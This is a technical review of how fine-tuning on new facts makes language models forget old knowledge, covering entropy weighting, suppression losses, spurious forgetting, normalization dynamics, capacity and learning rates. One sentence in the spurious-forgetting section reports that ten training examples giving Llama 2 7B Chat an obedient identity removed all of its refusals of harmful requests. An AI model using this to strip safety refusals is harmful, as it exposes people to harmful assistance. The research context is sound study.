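*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a training token a confident conflict when the model gives it a low probability and the entropy of the model's prediction is also low. In the paper's example, the training text says "truncated icosahedron" where the model predicts "ball". Text from people or other models contained a cluster of such tokens, but text the model had generated itself contained very few, since a model seldom generates a token to which it gives a very low probability.

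Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell familiar, new and contradicting facts apart before any training on those facts. For the original GPT-2 model, a classifier that used only the probabilities of the statement and its last few tokens sorted 85 percent of the facts correctly. Accuracy rose to 98 percent when the classifier also used information about how the model spread its probability over other tokens. This suggests that a statement's probability alone is not enough to fully separate the three kinds of fact. The task may have been easier than it would be in practice, because another language model had written the new facts about imaginary people and places.

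To test whether confident conflicts cause forgetting, Diao and colleagues ignored the loss on tokens that ranked in the lowest 15 percent for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the decline on tests of general ability. They attribute the decline to the large gradients that arise when a model is confident in a different token from the one in the training data.

For a training token of a given probability, though, the model's confidence in a single rival makes only a modest difference to the push. If the token has probability p, the gradient with respect to the scores has a length of about 1 − p when many rivals share the remaining probability, and √2 × (1 − p), or 41 percent more, when one rival has all of it. The total change can be exactly the same. Raising Greece from 0.005 to 0.9 increases its score relative to Italy's by about 7.5, whether Italy starts with all of the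 remaining 0.995 or shares it equally with 198 other countries. In the single-grid store, both cases would therefore reduce Milan's margin by the same amount.

Confident conflicts may still do more harm in real models because the new tokens often start with even lower probabilities, or because overturning a firm answer changes features that other answers rely on. The masking experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. It would be useful to compare it with masking equally improbable tokens in cases where the model is uncertain.

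### Weighting tokens by entropy

Instead of discarding confident conflicts, Diao and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a weight based on the entropy at that point in the text:

loss = −Σ w ln p(training token), where w = H of the 20 most probable tokens ÷ ln 20

The entropy of 20 tokens is at most ln 20, so the weight runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the model gives the training token a probability of 0.01 and another token 0.99. The weight is about 0.02, which reduces the push on the training token's score from 0.99 to about 0.02. If the model instead gives ten tokens, including the training token, a probability of 0.1 each, the weight is 0.77 and the push falls only from 0.9 to 0.69. Tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly also get small weights, but their prediction errors are already small.

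Diao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 19,000 solutions to math problems. They measured general ability as the average score on three tests: MMLU, an instruction-following test, and a Chinese test of working out what pronouns refer to. Average math scores were within one point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many points each model lost on the general tests.

| Model | Average, ordinary | Average, weighted | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, weighted |
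|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| GLM4 9B | 6.0 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.2 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 5.1 |

The weighting clearly improved the average, but the gains were smaller on MMLU, the test closest to factual knowledge. In the two larger models, the weighting prevented a little over a quarter of the drop in MMLU scores. In the smallest, ordinary fine-tuning had barely affected MMLU, and most of the improvement in the average came from the pronoun test. The results are therefore better evidence about general abilities than about old facts.

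The method also worked with other training material. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions lost 1.6 points on the general tests instead of 4.8, and its medical score was nearly the same. After training on software tool use, the loss was 3.6 points instead of 6.3, and the tool-use score was 60.8 instead of 61.4.

When Diao and colleagues removed the 15 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smallest model forgot little, but it scored 65.6 in mathematics, compared with 69.3 under the weighting. They take this to mean that confident conflicts contain something the model needs to learn. But the cutoff also removed tokens that the model had predicted confidently and correctly, so it isn't clear which tokens mattered. *KaFT* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about whole training examples. Fine-tuning on examples that strongly conflicted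 with the model's knowledge caused large drops in performance, but weighting the examples by their level of conflict worked better than removing them.

Entropy weighting reduces the damage largely by keeping the model from learning the contradicting facts. Ordinary fine-tuning drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, but with the weighting that loss stayed roughly constant. Diao and colleagues therefore advise against using it to correct outdated facts, and warn that it also protects the model's confident mistakes. The weighting may also do little to prevent damage from training on unknown facts. If the model is uncertain which country an invented place is in, the weight stays high, and the update can still disturb what the model knows about similar places.

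### Suppressing the outdated answer first

When the purpose of training is to replace an old answer, the model has to learn the contradiction. Guan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with a Continual Learning Setting*, propose first making the model less likely to give the outdated answer. They sample several answers to a question from the model and compare each with the new answer. Leaving out terms that don't affect the gradient, their loss is

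loss = −α Σ ln p(compatible answers) + β Σ ln p(conflicting answers)

α and β set the strength of each part. Reducing the first part makes the compatible answers more likely, and reducing the second makes the conflicting ones less likely.

The second part of the loss, which suppresses the outdated answer, reverses the effect of the prediction error. For a one-token answer with probability p, each step lowers the answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.999 when p is 0.001. Suppression therefore starts slowly when the model is confident in the answer and becomes strongest once the answer's probability is near zero. Because this part of the loss has no minimum, it can keep lowering the score long after the model has become unlikely to give the outdated answer.

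In the store, changing the order also wouldn't reduce the damage to neighboring facts. If the keys for Turin and Milan overlap by 0.7, lowering Italy's score for Turin by 5 lowers its score for Milan by 3.5, whether this happens before the model learns the new answer or at the same time. Any benefit in a real model would have to come from something the store leaves out, such as changes to the keys.

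In tests on Llama 3 8B, the suppression step alone helped the model learn a second round of altered answers, raising its accuracy on them from about 49 to 59 percent. To measure retention, Guan and colleagues tracked 3,000 additional facts from the first round while training the model on four more rounds of altered answers. Accuracy on these facts fell from 65 to 10 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, but ended at 60 percent with the full method. The full method also added paraphrases, background information and a filter for useful examples, any of which could have helped the model keep its old knowledge.

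## Sudden loss, recovery and slow erosion during fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on new facts can lose most of its old answers within a few hundred steps, before it has learned the new ones. Some of the lost answers may return later without further training on them, and then a more gradual forgetting begins. A wrong answer partway through training can therefore mean either that the model has erased the fact or that it temporarily can't retrieve it.

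### A collapse before the new facts are learned

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a small transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned the model on new people only. Its performance on the original people collapsed in the first few hundred steps, when it had learned very little about the new ones. Larger sets of new people made the collapse worse.

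Prediction error probably explains part of this. The model confidently gave wrong answers about people it had never seen, rather than spreading its probability over the possible answers, so fine-tuning began with large errors to correct. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people it had seen only rarely in training, there was no sudden collapse, and its accuracy on rare people rose from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

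The model's attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, unlike those in the experiments by Dang and colleagues, where the model attended less to names as it learned unknown facts. The model also kept some of the old facts. Its loss on them rose almost to the level of a model that knows only how common each answer is, but its accuracy stayed above zero. When the researchers trained a model on one group of people after another, its recall of an earlier group sometimes improved after first dropping, without any further training on that group. The researchers did not explain this improvement.

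Temporary drops had already been seen in image classifiers, where they are called the stability gap. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) reports that the gap widens as the new task becomes less like the old one. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), the gap appears even when the network keeps training on all its old data. In that case the old data can repair the damage, but a recovery without old data needs another explanation.

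### Retraining on some old facts restores others

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether the lost facts were still in the model. They pretrained a transformer on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about 50,000 of them. This second stage taught the model only how to answer questions about facts it had already learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps.

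They then took copies of the model from different points in training and retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions. They tested it on the other half, which covered different facts. Retraining can't teach a model facts that the retraining set doesn't contain, so a high score on the other half would mean that the model had kept those facts. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent. Even at the end of fine-tuning, after 62,500 steps, the score was 96 percent.

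Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They define it as a drop in performance on old material that can be reversed by training the model further on data that shares no knowledge with that material.

The retraining was short compared with the fine-tuning, but it took about twenty times as long as the collapse. It used half of the old questions, about 150,000, which is roughly 3,100 steps at their batch size. Another of their experiments, on behavior rather than facts, needed much less retraining. Llama 2 7B Chat at first refused every harmful request in a test. After training on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. After then training on ten examples of refusals, it refused about 99 percent. Refusing is a single habit that applies to many requests, so it may be easier to restore than thousands of separate facts.

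The old and new gradients also conflicted during the collapse. In the first 150 steps, the direction that reduced the loss on the new questions increased the loss on the old ones. These steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier training on old questions, while later steps changed the lower layers in very different directions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. When they kept the lower layers fixed, final accuracy on the old questions was 44 percent instead of 11, and the model still learned the new facts.

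This account describes what the model loses but not why learning about new people causes the loss. The old and new questions had the same format and asked about the same six attributes. Learning about 20 or 200 new people per task caused little forgetting, while learning about 2,000 caused more.

### How new answers move all the old facts together

Palit and colleagues looked for the cause in their two-layer network, which is small enough to analyze mathematically. They divided the possible answers into two halves and trained the network on two sets of old facts, set A with answers from one half and set B with answers from the other. Then they fine-tuned it on facts about new subjects, with answers only from B's half.

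Each key combines the shared and specific parts described earlier:

key = √α μ + √(1−α) e

Here μ is the shared direction, e is a random direction for each fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the shared part. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get the fact's internal vector, rescales that vector to a fixed length, and reads the answer from the result.

Training on the new facts changes the grid, which moves the internal vector of every old fact:

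change in old vector ≈ −η × average of [(k_new · k_old) δ_new]

The average runs over the new facts, and δ_new is the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its own internal vector. In a space of many dimensions, the specific parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular, so every overlap k_new · k_old is close to α. In the main experiments, where α was 0.5 and the vectors had 128 dimensions, a typical overlap was 0.5, give or take 0.08. The formula then simplifies to

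change in old vector ≈ −η α × (average of δ_new)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old vectors move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. This movement is the common shift.

The shift favors B's answers because every new fact pushes probability from A's half to B's. At first, the network's guesses about the new subjects come from both halves, but the right answers are all in B's half. The right answer within B's half varies from fact to fact, so the pushes towards particular answers mostly cancel.

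Suppose the shift adds 5 to the score of every answer in B's half.

| Old fact | Score of right answer | Best rival in A's half | Best rival in B's half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 8 | 5 | 4, rising to 9 | wrong |
| From B | 8, rising to 13 | 4 | 5, rising to 10 | right |

The right answer to the A fact scores lower than an answer from B's half, but still higher than every other answer in A's half. The network showed the same pattern. At the lowest point of the collapse, it recalled only 17 percent of the A facts, but for 93 percent of all the A facts it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half.

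When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves, the old vectors still moved together and nearly as far. But the shift pushed A's scores towards B's half only a tenth as strongly, and the network forgot gradually instead of collapsing. Reducing α also weakened the collapse.

### How normalization reverses the shift

Normalization rescales internal vectors to a fixed length, so a larger shift leaves a smaller share of that length for the rest of the vector. Suppose the part of a vector that is specific to its fact has length 3, and the shift adds a perpendicular part of length 4, making the total length 5. If normalization reduces the total to 1, the specific part shrinks to 0.6, whereas without the shift it would have been 1. A larger shift therefore weakens the answer that the specific part supports.

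Early in fine-tuning, the shift helps the network with the new facts, because their specific parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned them, those parts point to the right answers and the shift interferes, so training reduces it. The old vectors carry the same shift, so it shrinks for them too, and the network can recall many A facts again.

Palit and colleagues express this as an equation for the length s of the shift:

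rate of change of s = α√d × σ (σ m_shared − s m_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the specific part, assumed to be the same for all new facts. m_shared measures how much the shared direction favors a new fact's right answer, and m_own does the same for the specific part. Both are averages over the new facts and compare the right answer with the network's current average prediction rather than with the closest competing answer.

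With σ = 3, s = 4 and m_shared = 0.1, the bracket is 0.3 + 4 = 4.3 if m_own is −1, and the shift grows. If m_own is 1, the bracket is 0.3 − 4 = −3.7, and the shift shrinks. It would settle where the two terms cancel, at s = σ m_shared / m_own = 0.3.

Without normalization, the equation reduces to α m_shared, and nothing counteracts the shift. In an experiment, removing the normalization step made the A facts collapse, and they never recovered.

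The recovery is delayed because the network learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each one. With 128 new facts, each fact's own error affects its vector with a weight of 1/128, while the part the errors share affects every vector with a weight of 0.5, 64 times as much. The network therefore learns which half the new answers are in long before it learns which answer belongs to which subject.

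The gradient rule also implies that the same old and new facts can conflict at one stage of training and agree at another. While recall of the A facts is falling, the new facts' gradients conflict on balance with those of the A facts. When recall rises again without any training on A, the updates for the new facts must be helping the A facts on balance.

### Why some of the loss remains

Recall of A in the two-layer network recovered only to about 56 percent. One reason is that the correction to the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts approach zero, so part of the shift remains. Another is that the output layer, which turns internal vectors into scores, also learns to favor B's answers, and normalization doesn't reverse that change. When Palit and colleagues kept the output layer fixed during fine-tuning, recall recovered to 61 percent.

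Fact-specific drift, the movement left in each old vector after subtracting the average movement, causes the slow loss that follows. It is a sum of the new facts' errors, weighted by the small, random parts of the key overlaps. This sum contains no term for how far the old fact has already drifted, so nothing pulls it back. The drift continues as long as the new facts produce errors.

When the network got an A fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the closest key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. This suggests that at least some of the errors came from interference by the new facts rather than from general guessing.

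Preventing the sudden collapse doesn't stop the slow erosion. In one experiment, researchers removed the shared part of every update during training. The collapse disappeared and the network still learned the new facts, but after 5,000 steps it recalled 45 percent of the A facts, compared with 51 percent after ordinary training. The B facts, which were largely unaffected by the collapse because they had the same answers as the new facts, also eroded.

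### Subtracting the shift in small transformers

Palit and colleagues then repeated the experiment with transformers and invented biographies. Sets A and B had 2,000 people each, and their answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. The 500 new people had answers from B's half. One transformer had only attention layers, and another also had feed-forward layers.

To test whether the common shift caused the collapse, they measured how much each answer's score had changed since fine-tuning began. They averaged these changes over all the A facts about the same attribute, such as hometown, and subtracted the average from each fact's scores.

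| Model | A facts recalled at the lowest point | Right answer first within A's half | Recalled after subtracting the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 17% | 93% | 100% |
| Transformer, attention only | 12% | 86% | nearly all |
| Transformer with feed-forward layers | 53% | 97% | 99% |

Subtracting the average change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When the researchers kept the average change and removed everything specific to each fact, the attention-only model still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower. The shift brings many facts close to failing, and the drift then makes some of them fail. The calculation explains the collapse, but it needs the old facts, so it can't be used to prevent the collapse when they are unavailable.

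In the transformer with feed-forward layers, recall of A rose from 53 to 93 percent and then eroded to about 75 percent. The attention-only model ended at 29 percent after 1,200 steps.

The timing of the collapse depended on how well the model had learned the new facts, as the theory predicts. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the attention-only model reached its lowest point between steps 34 and 100, but by then it had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts. The percentage was higher with 125 new people instead of 500. In that case the collapse was shallower, and the model had learned 89 percent of the new facts by the time the collapse ended.

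The shift came mainly from the weights that determine what the attention layers write into the internal vectors. Restoring those weights to their earlier values removed 84 percent of the shift, while restoring the weights that control where attention goes removed only 11 percent. This is consistent with the stable attention patterns that Zucchet and colleagues observed.

The common shift may not explain every sudden collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the transformers forgot slowly. Zheng and colleagues also drew the answers for old and new people from the same pools, but their model still lost about 90 percentage points in 150 steps. They used 20,000 new people rather than 500 and a separate question-answering stage, and either might explain the difference. Palit and colleagues suggest that a shift towards the new answers may be one form of lost task alignment,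 but nobody has shown that it caused the collapse in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

### Invented people and real products in OLMo 2

The researchers had arranged the data for the small models so that a common shift would occur. To test whether one also arises in a model trained on ordinary text, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. The old facts were 422 entries from CounterFact, the dataset that Clemente and colleagues also used. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right first token for 87 percent of them.

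In one run, the new facts were about 250 invented people, each with a randomly assigned employer, birth city, citizenship and language. In another, they were 1,415 facts the model did not know, each naming the manufacturer of a real product. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked old fact, so the new answers corresponded to B's half.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93 percent in both runs, within 25 to 30 steps, and then fell. For every fact gained during the rise, the model had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers but had given a higher probability to some continuation that wasn't an answer. The fine-tuning documents always stated an answer at that point, so training on them made answers in general more likely.

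An ordinary language model has no single shared key direction to remove, so the researchers looked for the shift in the weight changes. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, the largest of which lies along the top singular direction. While the new facts all push the weights the same way, their shared push should make up much of this largest piece. The researchers subtracted it from the change in each of 112 weight matrices and tested the edited model. As a control, they subtracted a random rank-one piece of the same size. They restored the weights after each test so that the edits did not affect later training.

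| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled, no edit | Top direction removed | Random direction removed | New facts recalled, no edit | Top direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

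Removing the top direction restored most of the lost recall, and removing a random direction restored none. Much of the old knowledge was therefore still in the weights, even for products, where training alone never restored recall.

The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, so it might simply have undone part of the fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with the unedited model at an earlier step, when both recalled the same share of new facts. In the run with products, when both recalled 34 percent of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88 percent of the old facts and the unedited one 73 percent. When both recalled 66 percent of the new facts, the difference was smaller, at 79 against 72 percent. The edit therefore did more than undo part of the fine-tuning, although some of its benefit came with a loss of new facts.

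The model recovered lost answers during training only with the invented people, and even then most were still missing at step 400. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model can infer about an answer from the subject's name. It can't infer a person's employer from an invented name, so once it has learned which group of answers to choose from, the shared direction no longer helps and training can reduce the shift. With products, the model can use the name to narrow the choice, since a car model probably comes from a carmaker. The shared direction therefore remains useful for choosing among the new answers, and the shift persists.

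This means that m_shared stays well above zero in the equation for the shift. With σ = 3 and m_own = 1, as before, the shift settles at 0.3 if m_shared is 0.1 but at 3 if m_shared is 1. The regularities that help the model learn the products quickly may therefore keep it from recalling the old facts.

The evidence for this explanation comes from only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differ in other ways. The facts about invented people had 66 possible answers in total, while the products had 407 possible manufacturers. The model also learned the product facts much faster. At step 80, it had learned 46 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of the facts about people. A closer comparison would use the same products twice, once with their real manufacturers and once with the manufacturers shuffled. Palit and colleagues expect recovery through normalization to be weaker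 on real data than in their two-layer network, though they think the collapse may be more general.

### Fast and slow loss in other experiments

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar division without teaching a model any new facts. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules when generating text, but could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a text. The models lost this ability only after many times more training.

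A model trained on English and French behaved similarly when the researchers fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal vectors for French text deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that deterioration, but relearned it much less well if French returned afterwards.

The fast and slow losses responded differently to the learning rate, η. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about η. Over t steps, the weight moves about ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their directions vary at random. Cutting η to a third should therefore triple the number of steps needed to cover a given distance when the movement is steady, and multiply it by nine when the movement is random. The fast loss of behavior matched the threefold slowdown, and the slow loss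 of internal structure matched the ninefold one. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation between training batches.

The drift that Palit and colleagues describe comes from errors on the new facts and fades as the model learns them, whereas batch noise can continue after the average update has become small. The two may also respond to different remedies. In the grammar experiment, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the internal structure, although it did not prevent the early change in behavior. Kaplan and colleagues found that a similar penalty did not protect old answers, but they measured only whether the model answered correctly, not what it still held internally.

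O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for traces of lost facts in Qwen3 4B. They taught the model twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model ended up answering only 1 percent of the questions about earlier facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly.

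With the repeated statements, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the statement of that fact still kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. In these cases, 69 percent of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. As in the common shift, newer answers had displaced older ones, but the model still kept a trace of the older ones.

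Whether the model retained an earlier fact depended mainly on how it learned the later ones. Changing how the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference. For facts first taught by repetition, accuracy after ten more facts was 9 percent if the later facts were also taught by repetition and 48 percent if they were taught with varied examples. Repetition also moved the weights further, which may explain part of this difference in accuracy.

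A high log-probability for one statement is also weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than a restored correct answer. Part of the gain in log-probability may come from the statement's wording, which the later statements could reinforce. O'Neill and colleagues did not test whether retraining the model or changing its weights would make it answer the questions correctly again.

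## Model capacity and learning rate

A model can learn a new fact and keep an old one only if some setting of its weights produces correct answers about both. Whether such a setting exists depends on the model's capacity, which is the amount of information its weights can hold. The learning rate partly determines whether fine-tuning gets close to that setting.

### When two conflicting facts can both fit

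We can use gradient conflict to predict the effect of the next small step, but not to determine whether some other weights would fit both facts. For example, a store might have only two weights, a and b. The old fact's key is (1, 0), so its score is a. The new fact's key is (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6a + 0.8b. The target score is 1 for the old fact and −1 for the new one, and the loss is the squared distance from these targets.

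The weights start at (1, 0), where the old fact's score is correct. Training on the new fact alone moves them along the new key to (0.04, −1.28). The new score is then the correct −1, but the old score has fallen from 1 to 0.04. The weights (1, −2) would give the correct score for both facts. Training on both facts together in small steps reaches these weights, even though the two gradients conflict at every step after the first.

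Now suppose the store has only the weight a. Storing the old fact requires a to be 1, and storing the new one requires it to be about −1.67, so no training method can store both. Between those two values, any change in a that reduces the error on one fact increases the error on the other.

### How much a model can store

Researchers estimate capacity by training models on increasing amounts of material that they can only memorize, and measuring where the amount stored levels off. They express the result in bits per parameter (a single weight). *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used artificial facts and found 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate of the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random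 data and found about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found that they stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The paper describes its measurements as amounts the models did store, not as upper limits for the architecture.

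Morris and colleagues found that their models, once at capacity, memorized less of each text and relied more on general patterns, rather than simply overwriting old material with new. Isolated facts, such as the country of an invented place, offer few such patterns.

### English and Spanish in a very small model

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, studied what happens near the limit of a model's capacity. They first trained a small model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving. It could not reach a low loss on both languages, even though it saw both throughout training. The order of training can't explain this, so it is fairly direct evidence that the model had too little capacity for both.

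They then fine-tuned two small pretrained models on Spanish. The first had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a training budget, and the second on 17,000 per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for its 6 million parameters. During fine-tuning, a penalty discouraged each model from changing its predictions on text it had generated itself, a technique explained in a later section. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish, and changing the strength of the penalty only traded one for the other.

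In further runs, Marek and colleagues set a target loss on Spanish and varied the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small models and models that had trained for very long failed to reach the target within 100 epochs. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same loss on English. But in a similar experiment with mathematical text, adding the penalty reduced forgetting much more than making the model larger did.

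These experiments use model size and training length as a proxy for spare capacity and don't measure how much each model had stored. A model that misses its target after 100 epochs may still have spare capacity and be learning slowly. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer, though some widely used models are trained well into this range of tokens per parameter. According to Marek and colleagues, models designed to run with little compute may see up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

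### Why a million facts can still fit

Kaplan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to match each of a million random identifiers to a country, and it lost at most 4 points of accuracy on old facts. Storing these matches takes only about 7.6 million bits. The result is compatible with the Spanish results because the two models differ so much in size.

| Model size | Capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter | Share needed for a million assignments |
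|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 12 to 24 million bits | 32 to 64% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3 to 6 billion bits | 0.13 to 0.25% |

Memorizing the identifiers as well, at 32 bits for eight hexadecimal digits, would bring the larger model's total to about 40 million bits, at most 1.3 percent of its capacity. So even if pretraining had filled the model completely, the new information would have needed to replace very little of the old.

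Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why the same model lost 39 points when the places had realistic names. Weights that store both the old facts and these new ones very probably exist, but training on the new facts alone doesn't reach them, just as it didn't reach (1, −2) in the two-weight store.

### Why larger steps do more harm for the same learning

A larger step changes old answers more than a smaller one, but it also teaches the model more, so a fair comparison holds the amount of learning fixed. If a run with large steps and a run with small steps moved the weights along the same straight line to the same point, they would do the same damage. Large steps do more damage because the weights have to move further to learn the same amount.

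The second-order term of the Taylor expansion explains why, this time applied to the new fact's own loss. Let |g| be the length of the new gradient and h the curvature of the new loss in that direction. One step of plain gradient descent gives

fall in new loss ≈ η|g|² × (1 − ηh/2)

The same step moves the weights a distance of η|g|. Dividing one by the other gives

distance per unit of learning ≈ 1 / (|g| × (1 − ηh/2))

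With h = 10 and a gradient of constant length, the learning rate has these effects.

| Learning rate η | Distance for the same learning, relative to tiny steps | Steps needed, relative to η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 5.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.005 | 50 |

Lowering the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.01 nearly halves the distance. Lowering it further to 0.001 reduces the distance by only another 4 percent and takes almost ten times as many steps. At η = 0.2, which is 2/h, each step overshoots so far that the model learns nothing.

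Small steps also average out random differences between batches. If η times the number of steps stays fixed, to keep the total learning the same, the random part of the movement grows with the square root of η, so a tenfold smaller rate cuts it to about a third. No learning rate, however, removes the damage from the average gradient. In the two-weight store, training on the new fact alone ends at (0.04, −1.28) no matter how small the steps are.

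Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, derive a limit with the same structure. For a given improvement Δ on the new material, the rise in loss on the old material is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

Here λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged.

### What the learning-rate sweeps found

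To isolate the effect of step size, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower rates preserved more English, with or without the penalty on changed predictions. The benefit levelled off, consistent with the formula. Below a certain rate, dividing the rate by ten multiplied the number of steps by ten and produced much the same model.

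In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on conversations and tested them on six tasks of general ability. Among runs with the same training loss, those with higher learning rates again scored lower on the general tasks.

They also measured the angle between the main directions of the internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. At the same training loss, higher learning rates produced a larger angle, and most of the difference arose in the first steps. They tested points along each update and found that the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step length, while the loss improved by less and less. Longer steps therefore changed the internal vectors more for the same improvement in the loss.

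Lin and colleagues report some of the largest effects. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. For each run they kept the version with the best medical score, then tested it on mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Model | Medical score, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical score, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 10⁻⁶ | General score, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
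|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the lower rate cost 2.4 points of medical accuracy and saved 31 points on the general tests.

The safe rate also depended on the training text. When Lin and colleagues trained a model to classify products by giving only a label, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶. When the text included reasoning, the lower rate was better. They attribute this to the number of tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. According to their theory, the largest safe step shrinks as the square root of that number grows. Short answers to factual questions contain few tokens, but most of them are improbable if the facts are new to the model.

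In a short run, a lower learning rate can do more damage than a higher one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning for one epoch. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, rose from 61.8 percent to 69.3 with a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but fell to 58.6 with 10⁻⁵. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 54.3 with the higher rate and to 40.5 with the lower one. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the MMLU-Pro score to 69.4 but left instruction-following at 41.6.

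These runs stopped at different training losses, so they don't contradict the comparisons by Marek and by Rofin. The slower run may have stopped during a temporary dip like the collapses in the previous section, although the lasting decline in instruction-following suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Lowering the learning rate without training for longer may therefore end a run after the early damage but before the recovery.

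### Matching the learning rate to the loss

Fine-tuning usually raises the learning rate briefly at the start, then lowers it for the rest of the run. The rate is therefore near its highest when the model's prediction errors are still large. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a method called FINCH that does the opposite. Its bound on the harm from one step is proportional, for small steps, to η times the square root of the batch loss. FINCH keeps that product constant:

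η = κ / √(batch loss)

The constant κ sets how much change each step may cause. In practice, the method uses a running average of recent losses and caps the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵. If κ is 10⁻⁵, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ at a loss of 4 and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a loss of 0.25, and it reaches the cap at a loss of 0.04.

One test closely matches the case of learning new facts. The researchers trained two models on question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then asked the models reworded multiple-choice questions about those authors. Before training, the models got about 53 percent right. The table also gives the change in points on four general tests, including MMLU.

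| Model and method | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on general tests | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 83.5% | −9.6 | −19.6 |
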